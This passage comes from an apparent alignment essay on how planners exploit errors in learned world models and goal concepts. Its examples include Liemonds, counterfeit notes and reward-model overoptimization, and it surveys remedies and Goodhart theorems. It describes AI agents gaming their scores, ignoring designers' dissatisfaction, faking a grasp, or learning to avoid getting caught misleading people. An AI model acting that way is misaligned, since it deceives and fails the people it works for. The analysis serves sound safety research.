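Random picking would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the world model was no use for choosing among plans that a search had optimized against it. It chose better among the recorded plans, but these had been made for other goals and left the robot further from the goal. The generator gave the best results, and picking from 100 of its proposals brought the real distance down to 20.2 without any gradient search.

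The search method seems to affect how badly the world model mispredicts the outcome. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient search with the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans, keeps the best few and samples again around them. On 50 maze problems, the gap between the predicted and real distance to the goal grew steadily under gradient search but was almost absent under the cross-entropy method. A gradient indicates exactly which tiny changes to an action will improve the prediction, including changes that improve it only because of a flaw in the world model.

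Unlike some other comparisons, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. A planner that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the world model more than sampling alone did. Much of the overestimate probably came from the training method, which was designed to bias value estimates upward, rather than from search.

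Extra search can also turn a success into a failure. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied the number of improvement steps at a single decision in a task where a simulated pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position. With 4, 8 and 12 steps, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases. In one case, the plan from 4 steps had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plan from 8 steps had a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. All the changes came from one scene out of eight, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. Chen also notes that the fault could lie in how the planner measured distance to the goal, which would make the error a misclassification.

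### Acting briefly and replanning

The most common protection is to plan many steps ahead, carry out only the first one or few, check the result and plan again. Engineers call this model-predictive control. If the diamond agent expects the press to reach 55,000 atmospheres within an hour and the gauge shows 48,000 after ten minutes, the agent starts its next plan from 48,000 rather than from the pressure it had predicted.

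*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) in the opposite order from their real results. The paper proves that whenever the available policies include a continuous range, every world model is exploitable unless its ranking matches the real one exactly, or the ranking is trivial because every policy gets the same value. Roughly, the proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change improves the predicted result and worsens the real one, the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical, except in the trivial case. The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

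The theorem doesn't mean that a planner will find such a pair or that the mistake will be large. The paper therefore also asks when the world model and reality can't disagree by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the predicted and the real probability of any next-step event, in any situation and for any action. The disagreement stays within the tolerance if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count in its score, is at most

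$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, this simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A world model with $\delta=0.01$ is safe for 11 steps, and one with $\delta=0.0001$ is safe for 101, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a world model about a hundred times as accurate. The result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions. Nobody knows $\delta$ for a learned world model of a real laboratory.

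Replanning updates the agent's starting point but doesn't change the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain grip will lift a crucible, the agent will try it, see the crucible still on the bench, and may predict success for the same grip again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only a small difference between predicted and actual returns when its planner swung up a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning were the reason. But Liu and colleagues' maze robot also replanned throughout, and the original planner still reached only 72% of its goals on average.

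Replanning also repeats the search at every decision, which multiplies the computing time. In Agrawal and colleagues' block-pushing task, the cross-entropy method took between a few minutes and more than half an hour on one A100 processor to plan a single sequence of actions. Another drawback is the short planning horizon. A planner that looks only an hour ahead gains nothing within that horizon by starting a synthesis that takes several days, unless a value function estimates what the half-finished work is worth, and that estimate introduces its own errors.

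### Collecting data where the planner goes wrong

Engineers can repair the world model itself by carrying out the planner's chosen plans, recording what happens and training the model on the results. The new data covers the situations the planner looks for, which the original data may have missed.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network to improve a simulated robot arm's plans for moving a cube by repeatedly testing them in a world model. When they examined its failures, they found that one of their two world models predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. They retrained both world models on the planner's own attempts and then retrained the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with the model that had predicted the false grasps, and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the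 other. The second gain is larger than it looks, since an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these trials. False grasps became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling say that exploitation of model errors did not disappear and that they can't yet predict when it will return.

Agrawal and colleagues got a more discouraging result from a similar method. They ran gradient search, used a simulator to see where its plans really led, and added those results to the training data. Success stayed at 76% in the block-pushing task and at 80% in a task where the agent must get past a wall. Only the point-maze task improved, from 68% to 88%, and the gap between predicted and real distances did not shrink.

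Agrawal and colleagues got better results with a different kind of training. They altered the recorded states and actions slightly, in whichever direction most increased the world model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. Success rose to 92% on block-pushing, 96% on the wall task and 98% on the maze. They attribute this to smoother predictions. After the training, small changes to an action no longer caused sudden jumps in the predicted outcome, so a gradient search had fewer false improvements to follow. The method needs no simulator, but engineers have to choose the size of the alterations, and performance drops if they are too large, presumably because a noticeably different action leads to a different next state.

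Nobody has shown why retraining on the planner's plans helped one team more than the other. The two teams used different planners and mostly different tasks, and Sommer and Schilling retrained the planner as well as the model. One plausible explanation is that a missed grasp is a single, specific mistake that examples can correct, while a gradient search can exploit many small irregularities in the model and will find others when training removes a few.

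The main drawback of this remedy is that somebody has to carry out the plans the world model overrates. That does little harm in a simulator. In the diamond laboratory, it might mean running the press beyond its limits until a seal bursts, and for some plans even a single failure would be unacceptable.

### Marking down uncertain predictions

A planner can avoid some bad plans without trying them if it can detect where its world model is unreliable. One way is to train an ensemble of world models on the same data, starting each from different random weights. The models tend to agree about situations the data covers well and disagree about those it covers poorly. The planner then scores a plan by the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement.

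Suppose five models predict 70, 40, 30, 10 and 50 diamonds for the untested synthesis, and 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 for mining. The averages are 40 and 10, and the standard deviations are 20 and about 0.6. The agent's decision depends on how large a penalty the designers choose. If the penalty is twice the standard deviation, the synthesis scores 0 and mining about 8.7, so the agent mines. If the penalty equals the standard deviation, the synthesis scores 20 and the agent tries it.

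With five models, both training and planning take about five times as much computation. *Dream-MPC* mentions ensembles as a further way to reduce exploitation, citing their use in the planner TD-MPC2. But an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its models share. If the training data contains no case of a seal bursting, all five may confidently predict that the seal will hold. The planner searches for high penalized scores, so among the bad plans that remain, it will favour those that all five models overrate.

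Two reinforcement learning methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, discourage the agent from relying on uncertain predictions when it learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more data. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, and the penalty grows with the world model's uncertainty. MOReL treats any step into a poorly known situation as ending the episode with a bad result.

Both rely on making estimates low enough that the outcome is no worse than predicted. Let $u(p)$ be a penalty at least as large as the world model's error for plan $p$. The penalized score $s(p)-u(p)$ can never exceed the true value, so the plan with the highest penalized score will do at least as well as its own penalized score and that of every plan the agent rejected. If mining has an estimate of 10 and a penalty of 1, the agent will get at least 9 diamonds from whichever plan has the highest penalized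 score. But this guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error, which is hardest to estimate for unfamiliar plans.

Recent systems often restrict the search instead. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that takes over when a robot's usual control policy gets into trouble. The planner samples actions near the one the policy would have chosen, which reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it. Liu and colleagues let their planner make short adjustments to their generator's proposals, with a penalty for moving far from the original. Sommer and Schilling limited each action to a range based on the demonstrations.

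All these methods give up some good plans along with the bad ones. If the laboratory could really make 40 diamonds with a new process, a cautious agent might go on mining 10 at a time forever. Caution also limits data collection, because an agent that avoids uncertain plans never finds out which of them work. Some older exploration methods, such as R-Max, instead assume that unknown situations are good so that the agent will visit them. An agent could explore in a simulator or a test laboratory and plan cautiously elsewhere, if what it learned in testing still holds there.

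### When reality corrects the error

The agent can use its own concept to recognize a misprediction once it knows the outcome, so ordinary training can correct the world model without a chemist's help. A commenter on the forum essay argued that people and companies manage with poor models of the world in the same way. A company that wants to pay less tax doesn't need a perfect model of the tax system, because it can try something, see what happens and adjust.

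Learning from mispredicted outcomes works well for steps that the agent repeats often and can undo. If a press setting fails, the agent loses a morning but has a better forecast the next day. But the result has to improve its forecasts for other plans too. Suppose the agent has unbiased estimates for a thousand equally good plans. About 500 of the estimates will be too high. If each trial corrected only the estimate for the plan just tried, the agent could be disappointed about 500 times before it ran out of overrated plans. The agent also gets no correction for good plans that it underrates, because it doesn't try them.

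When outcomes depend on chance, a single result is weak evidence about the world model's accuracy. Suppose the model gives a synthesis a 50% chance of working and the real chance is 5%. A failure is 95% likely at the real chance and 50% likely at the forecast one, so one failure favours the real figure by only 1.9 to 1. Five failures in a row favour it by about 25 to 1. Smith and Winkler make a related point about business decisions, where the decision-maker typically never learns the true value of the chosen option and sees only one result.

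Correcting the world model after a plan fails doesn't help if the plan runs only once. The agent might blast open a hillside because its world model predicts 60 diamonds underneath, and destroy a small deposit that would have yielded 10. The failure improves the agent's forecasts for other hillsides, but the deposit is gone. Replanning after each step doesn't help if the blast is the first step.

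Some outcomes never reach the agent's training data because nobody observes them. Suppose the agent compares a hundred companies that could store its diamonds, and its world model wrongly predicts that the stones will be safe with one whose staff steal them. If nobody ever counts the stones, the prediction stays wrong and the agent keeps sending diamonds there. Training removes errors where somebody measures the result, so the overestimates that survive will tend to involve effects that nobody measures.

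Feedback can also arrive too late. If the agent uses its whole stock on a process that should produce 10,000 diamonds in eighty years, it could make the same mistake many times before the first result comes in. Another commenter on the essay suggested planning for such uncertainty by adding an early experiment or a step that will reveal which assumption was wrong. The agent could run the process on a small sample for a year and stop if no crystals formed. That would catch a mistake about how the crystals begin to grow, but not one about what happens in the fortieth year.

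## When the concept misjudges a correctly predicted outcome

Checking the result reveals a misprediction. But when the agent checks the imitation stones, it finds no error, because it made exactly the 100 it planned and its concept still classifies them as diamonds.

### Counterfeit money and Liemonds

The best-developed examples come from a long LessWrong debate about whether a planner would exploit the mistakes in its own value function. In one, an agent wants a million dollars and rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. When it considers buying a printing press, its world model correctly predicts the paper, the ink and the finished notes, and may even predict how angry the designers will be. The value function gives this future a high score, so the agent prints the money and gets exactly what it planned for. The participant who described the case added that the humans' dissatisfaction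 would be their problem, not the agent's.

The other example is the Liemond, an imaginary stone that fits the agent's concept of diamond but isn't a diamond. Liemonds are also much easier to make in bulk. Suppose the press needs an hour for a diamond and a minute for a Liemond. In a day the agent can make 24 diamonds or 1,440 Liemonds, and it makes the Liemonds because they score higher. The misprediction is zero and the misclassification is 1,440. A better world model makes the problem worse. If the agent learns from it how to make a Liemond in 30 seconds, it makes 2,880 a day and the designers still have no diamonds.

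### Why the error might persist

Once its designers stop labelling outcomes, the agent may never correct such a mistake. It counts the diamonds in a predicted future using only its concept. Learning to predict better doesn't test the concept, because a prediction can be right in every detail whatever score the concept gives it. The agent therefore has no internal signal that a warehouse full of Liemonds is a failure. This argument isn't backed by an experiment. While the designers are still labelling outcomes, a chemist's finding that the stones include no diamonds can correct the concept, at least for the stones the chemist sees.

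The claim that the concept is the only standard is doubtful for an agent that can read. One participant expected an agent with a vague concept of diamond to find out what the word refers to by consulting books, visiting jewellers and studying how diamonds form. Almost everything it learned this way would help it get diamonds rather than Liemonds. But this knowledge helps only if the agent's goal is to get whatever the word turns out to refer to. A person who hears from a gemmologist that their ring holds moissanite is usually disappointed, because they wanted whatever the experts call a diamond. An agent that scores stones by a fixed pattern of activation could learn that every jeweller calls its stones fakes and still give them full marks. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. It also argues that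 AI systems acquire human-like concepts early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives.

Better prediction can also test the concept, if the network uses the same representation to predict how stones behave and to score them. Moissanite splits a ray of light in two and diamond doesn't, so a network that treats them alike will mispredict what light does in one of them, and training will push it to tell them apart. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as normal in the history of inquiry, where concepts split, merge and change names as people revise their explanations to predict more.

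A split doesn't settle which part the goal should follow. The network might end up with one direction for diamonds, one for Liemonds and the old one for both. All three are useful for prediction, but prediction training doesn't indicate which one the planner should use. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this problem concept extrapolation. A concept is a loose bundle of associations that shift as a system learns, so a goal attached to one can shift too. Byrnes also considers that an AI might drop a confused concept and build new ones, which would start with no value attached and leave the AI indifferent to them.

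The agent can still contain a sign of the failure, because a good world model would predict that the designers will reject the stones. That prediction just doesn't affect the agent's score. The designers could subtract points whenever the world model predicts a rejection, but then the agent could raise its score by making Liemonds that the designers can't recognize.

### Differences that the score ignores

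The main objection in the debate concerned the value function's inputs. An agent can't plan to print counterfeit money unless its world model represents printing presses and forged notes. In most designs, the value function receives the same description of the world as the planner. The objector therefore found it strange that the planner would respond to these features while the value function would not.

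The reply was that a value function only has to turn a state of the world into a number. A good one ignores many differences that the world model represents, such as the colour of the diamonds. A small example shows how training can leave it ignoring a difference that matters. Let $x_1$ be the number of hard, sparkling stones in a predicted outcome and $x_2$ the number of those that contain silicon, and suppose that the concept's score is

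$$c=x_1+b\,x_2.$$

The correct value of $b$ is $-1$, so that silicon stones aren't counted. But if no stone in the training data contained silicon, $x_2$ was always zero and every value of $b$ fits the data equally well. A training method biased toward small weights will set $b=0$. The concept then counts silicon stones as diamonds, even though the world model represents the silicon and passes that information on. The objection still has some merit, because a value function that receives the information needs only a labelled example to start using it.

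The objector also doubted that the agent would propose counterfeiting. It earned money during training by doing paid work, so it learned to propose paid work, and printing money takes different steps. Similarly, the objector argued, someone trying to make diamonds may accidentally produce all kinds of rubbish, but not Liemonds. The reply was that a planner that could think of opening a printing shop could also think of printing banknotes, just as Nikola Tesla could invent motors he had never seen. The objector agreed that a smart agent could think of the plan but denied that it would want to carry it out. This part of the debate is about how planners search and what they plan for, so whoever is right, the concept still overrates any Liemond plan that reaches the scoring step.

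### What training leaves undecided

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem with $b$. In their example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and developers train an AI to give the right label. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, an AI that reports whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot.

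According to the theorem, if a training method doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and an AI can learn to predict them, every agent that performs optimally imitates the engineer. The underlying definition requires the agent to stay fully competent in the new situations while pursuing the wrong objective, which rules out failures of prediction and closely matches misclassification.

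The theorem for perfect labels shows only that the bad outcome is possible. Real training methods are biased towards some solutions, such as those with small weights in the example, and these biases may favour either concept. The proof also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover an AI whose concepts are unlike ours.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such preferences in a toy setting. They trained agents to find an object such as a red cross in a maze, in one stage or in two stages with different objects. They then put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Training had not fixed these choices, yet a simple ranking of objects for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in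 about 90% of the pairs not used to make the ranking.

Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. So when training leaves an agent's goal undecided, the agent can still pursue a definite goal, which depends on what its network learns easily and what it learned first. Brown and Young used one kind of network and trained each agent only once. Their agents also had no separate world model, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the error came from the concept.

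More data would remove some of these gaps. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some will always remain, because no finite dataset fully matches the range of cases it represents. Its example is an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves and may fail when an insect appears against another background. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the remaining errors are large or that a planner could gain from them. A concept that fails to recognize a diamond against an unusual background does much less harm than one that counts Liemonds as diamonds.

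Some gaps come from the training data rather than the learning algorithm. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses classifiers that tell water birds from land birds partly by the water behind them, and proposes comparing them with an idealized predictor given the same data. If the ideal predictor would avoid the mistake, a better algorithm may help. If it would make the same mistake, the designers must be relying on knowledge that the data doesn't contain, and they need to identify and supply it. Similarly, someone who has seen only silicon-free diamonds and has never heard of chemistry has no reason to reject a Liemond.

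### Whether natural concepts leave room for Liemonds

Natural abstraction is a more hopeful possibility. If different networks converge on nearly the same concept of diamond, a goal attached to that concept is unlikely to end up aimed at a rough approximation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several hypotheses of this kind, but also notes evidence that humans and machines don't always share concepts.

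The most exact support comes from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different internal variables. Suppose a chemist and an AI observe the two halves of a stone, and the chemist's variable is the material. The material is a natural latent if either half alone reveals it and if, once it is known, one half carries no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in this case, any variable the AI uses to explain the whole connection between the halves must determine the material. They also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee.

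This is a strong result, but it guarantees only that the AI's variable contains the information. The AI could have a variable fine enough to separate diamonds from Liemonds while its planner uses a coarser concept that includes both. The approximate version of the theorem also limits disagreement only on average. If half of all stones are diamonds and the AI's concept wrongly accepts one stone in a million, knowing the AI's verdict leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty on average about the chemist's. A planner that can mass-produce that one stone can still exploit the error. A stone that nobody has ever made hardly affects the average at all.

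Wentworth and Lorell give a worked example in which most of the disagreement lies at a boundary. Somebody flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times and records whether heads or tails came up more often. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines this record to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of 0.5.

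The hope is weaker for human values. Wentworth later explained that the 70% estimate from 2020 was meant to cover the things people care about, such as trees or other people, and left open whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. Even if a network has a good concept of human values, training may not select it. *Alignment By Default* describes how training might do so. The designers collect rough data on what people want, and training selects the network's existing concept of human values because it fits this data well. The data has to be good enough to point to that concept, but too noisy for the network to do better by modelling how the designers collected it. Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance of success, assuming the concept exists, and warned that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

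A commenter argued that a network that predicts people very well will have concepts for what people say about their values, probably a separate one for each of several groups, as well as a concept of what they value. If the training data consists of what people say, at least one of the concepts of what they say is likely to fit it better. Wentworth agreed and said this was why the plan would probably fail even if natural abstraction holds. The commenter suggested temporarily removing those concepts so that training would select the concept of what people value, but nobody in the exchange knew how to do this.

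Byrnes similarly argues that "don't be misleading" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an AI to learn the second first, because people react visibly when they catch somebody misleading them. Byrnes also thinks the natural-abstraction argument leaves out the future. To judge a new technology, an AI has to judge the world the technology would create, and the natural concepts in that world may differ from today's.

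### Lab-grown, simulated and undecided cases

Some results look like Liemonds but aren't. A flawless diamond made in a press has the same lattice as a mined one, so a chemist counts it as a diamond, and the concept is right to do the same. If the designers had meant only mined stones, counting it would be a misclassification. The intended classification can also change while the stones stay the same, as when the US Federal Trade Commission dropped the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond in 2018.

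The chemist can just as easily tell that simulated diamonds aren't diamonds. Suppose the agent plans to fill a data centre with detailed simulations of diamonds, and its world model correctly predicts rows of computers that contain no diamonds. If the concept gives this outcome a high score because the simulated lattices match the pattern it learned, the entire score is error, since the correct score is zero.

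Simulated people are much harder to judge than stones, because a chemist can test a stone but no test can settle whether uploading someone saves their life. A participant in the Liemond debate imagined somebody who values saving lives and decides the best way is to freeze people's heads and later upload their minds into a pleasant simulation. By the standard of natural selection, this is a bizarre mistake, since uploaded people have no genes to pass on. The person may see it as a straightforward way to save lives, while others would say it saves nobody.

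When there is no settled verdict, the designers can still check the concept's score against a range of acceptable scores. Suppose they would accept any diamond count from 0 to 5 for a batch of drill bits coated with diamond-like carbon. A score of 3 would not be an error, but a score of 50 would be too high by at least 45. For a concept like "flourishing", though, the range could be so wide in a strange future that it rules out very little.

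Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty because the phrase "human flourishing" seems to apply sensibly to any future. When we ask whether some strange future is an example of it, we mostly ask ourselves whether that future seems good, and we draw on all our moral reactions to answer. An AI would compare the future with the pattern it had learned, without those reactions to correct it.

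A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude Opus models already reason well about moderately unfamiliar moral cases, with intuitions drawn from human writing and from later training on written principles. People also learn much of their morality from their culture, and for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery. Byrnes had partly anticipated this reply, arguing that language models can judge science-fiction scenarios sensibly, but that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these scenarios aren't new to the models in the way the modern world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. The disagreement is hard to test because any scenario people can write down may resemble something they have already written.

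### Repairing the concept

The most direct fix is to add examples that distinguish the intended concept from the alternatives. In the formula $c=x_1+b\,x_2$, a single silicon stone labeled "0 diamonds" is enough to set $b$ to $-1$. A learned concept has far more weights, so the designers need many such examples and have to know where to find them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to automatically find situations where the agent's goal and the intended goal favor different actions. The method uses regret, which is how far an agent's reward falls short of the highest reward it could have got. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret in exactly these situations, so training that seeks out high regret keeps returning to them, even if they are rare in ordinary data. The paper reports that this reduces goal misgeneralization. However, calculating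 regret requires the true reward, which for an unfamiliar stone means asking a chemist.

Engineers who train image classifiers often alter a labelled image slightly and assume that the label stays the same, which saves them from labelling new images by hand. A commenter on adversarial examples pointed out that one can't assume this when the label is how good a situation is. For example, two descriptions of an operation may differ only in whether the patient agreed to it. People would have to label each new case themselves, which is slow, and their judgements may have similar flaws.

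The order of the examples may matter too. When the two successive goals in Brown and Young's mazes shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. An agent that has already learned to look for sparkle may therefore learn little about hardness from stones that are both hard and sparkling. It should learn more from soft, sparkling stones labelled as worthless, because sparkle alone would earn no reward.

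Another fix is to keep several concepts that all fit the data and let the agent act only where they agree. Suppose one concept responds to sparkle, another to how well a stone conducts heat, and a third to the absence of double refraction.

| Stone | Sparkles | Conducts heat well | No double refraction | Chemist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | yes | yes | yes | diamond |
| Cubic zirconia | yes | no | yes | not diamond |
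| Moissanite | yes | yes | no | not diamond |
| Cubic silicon carbide | yes | yes | yes | not diamond |

Each candidate accepts at least two kinds of fake, but together they reject cubic zirconia and moissanite. The agent can use the lowest of the candidates' scores, which can't exceed the chemist's count as long as at least one candidate doesn't overrate the outcome. All three accept cubic silicon carbide, a different crystal form of the compound in moissanite. Candidates trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes like this one.

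Requiring agreement can also rule out too much. If one learned candidate counts only mined stones as diamonds, nothing the press makes will pass. Candidates for "human values" might disagree about almost any new situation. Byrnes mentions that an AI might end up disliking every option and do nothing until its competitors overtook it.

An agent can instead treat disagreement as a reason to ask. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions work from 2024 on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to consult an expert. Asking works well for misclassification, because a chemist who sees the prediction can correct the concept before the agent makes anything. The chemist's judgment of the predicted outcome doesn't help with a misprediction, because it can't show whether the prediction will come true.

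The agent still has to notice that it should ask. All three candidates accept cubic silicon carbide, so the agent would make the stones without asking. The answers also have to be right. If people make predictable mistakes about hard cases and the agent learns from their answers, the best-performing agent will learn the mistakes too, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of the AI with the fallible engineer.

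If the designers have not yet judged whether something is a diamond, asking them leads them to form a judgment, and the wording of the question can affect it. They might count the coated drill bits as diamonds if the agent describes the bonds between the carbon atoms, but reject them if it mentions that the coating is a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

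## How hard a search must press before it finds a concept's mistakes

All three candidate concepts misclassify cubic silicon carbide, but this does no harm until the agent considers a plan that would make some. A planner that compares ten ordinary plans may never come across such a plan, while one that compares a billion probably will. How much search pressure a concept can withstand depends mainly on how large its rarest errors are and whether they affect good plans or bad ones.

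### Value plus independent error

The simplest model writes a plan's score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the plan's true value and $X$ is an error independent of $V$. The error can come from the prediction or the concept. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, represent search as picking at random among the plans that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means more search pressure.

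Suppose the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are both normally distributed around zero with equal variances. A plan that scores $t$ then has an expected true value of $t/2$, by Smith and Winkler's formula for correcting estimates. The value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each supplies half of the score.

If the true yields of the diamond agent's plans vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and the errors have the same standard deviation, the best-looking of a hundred plans scores about 34 and yields about 27 diamonds. The best-looking of a million scores about 48 and yields about 34. A larger search widens the gap between score and yield, as the optimizer's curse implies, but it also increases the yield.

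This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. If values and errors are both normally distributed, a very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the values are not, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary plan with an enormous error.

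Suppose the yields are as before, but the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $1/x^3$. For large $t$, plans that score at least $t$ above average have a true yield only about $48/t$ above average. A plan that scores 40 above average should yield about 21 diamonds, and one that scores 400 above average about 20.1. With normally distributed errors, a plan that scored 40 above average would yield about 40 diamonds.

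*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general versions, assuming that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite mean. If $X$ is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and its tail is heavier than $V$'s by more than a linear factor, the expected value of the selected plan returns to the plain average as the threshold rises. If instead the tail of $X$ falls off faster than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

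"Catastrophic" here means only that a planner that searches very hard does no better than one that picks at random. Under independence, it can't do worse than random on average.

### Errors that depend on the value

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay found independence implausible. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but in a world with far more mannequins than people they would indicate nothing. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written to manipulate experts. In both cases the error is largest in the situations a strong search would look for. Thomas and Kwa had already called independence a strong assumption. In a reply about *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, they explained that earlier work had covered goals that conflict with their proxies, and that they wanted to show search can fail even without such a conflict.

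Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If value and error are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the expected value of plans that score above a high threshold $t$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t.$$

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome in this case, and that more search still brings more value. But they assume that the value varies more than the error, which guarantees that $a+c$ is positive. Without that assumption, the formula can give the opposite result. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the fraction is $-1/4$, so a score of 8 goes with an expected value of about $-2$. The plans that the concept overrates most are then the bad ones, and more search steadily lowers the expected value of the chosen plan, even though no distribution has a heavy tail.

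Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage if they depend on the value. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the value can't fall below zero and the largest errors occur when it is close to zero. Selecting for high scores then drives the expected value down to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the value has no minimum and the error's tail is thickest for the worst outcomes, the loss has no limit.

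A search can also fail because the errors are too small for excellent plans. Kwa and colleagues suppose that value follows a standard normal distribution and that the score is exactly right for every plan whose value is above 1 or below $-1$. For the mediocre plans in between, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is then far more likely to belong to a mediocre plan with a large positive error than to a plan worth 6. They give the expected value under extreme selection as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better mediocre plans are still more likely to get a high score. The correction doesn't undermine their point, since the expected value would have grown without limit if the errors had been just as large for excellent plans.

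### Over-optimizing a learned reward model

Most of the measurements come from language models. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use its score to train a language model or to choose among the model's answers. The reward model scores an answer that already exists, so no world model is involved and every error is a misclassification.

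The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels. They then optimized answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

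Gao and colleagues applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model is gradually trained to write answers that get higher proxy scores. The researchers measured the pressure by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 units (called nats) for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand.

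With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A proxy that gave its best results when picking from 32 answers would therefore lose the whole gain when picking from about 60,000.

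Larger proxies and more data made the decline smaller. A penalty on KL divergence only stopped the training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The experiment leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model were roughly normal. For random text, one reward model's scores were also roughly normal, and the other's were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors are dependent, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward also make an answer worse. For example, if longer answers are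 usually better in the training data, a proxy may favour length even where it no longer helps, and the answers become bloated. But they didn't test Gao and colleagues' models, which may have had heavy-tailed errors.

The most recent results concern how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simple model in which the rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

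$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

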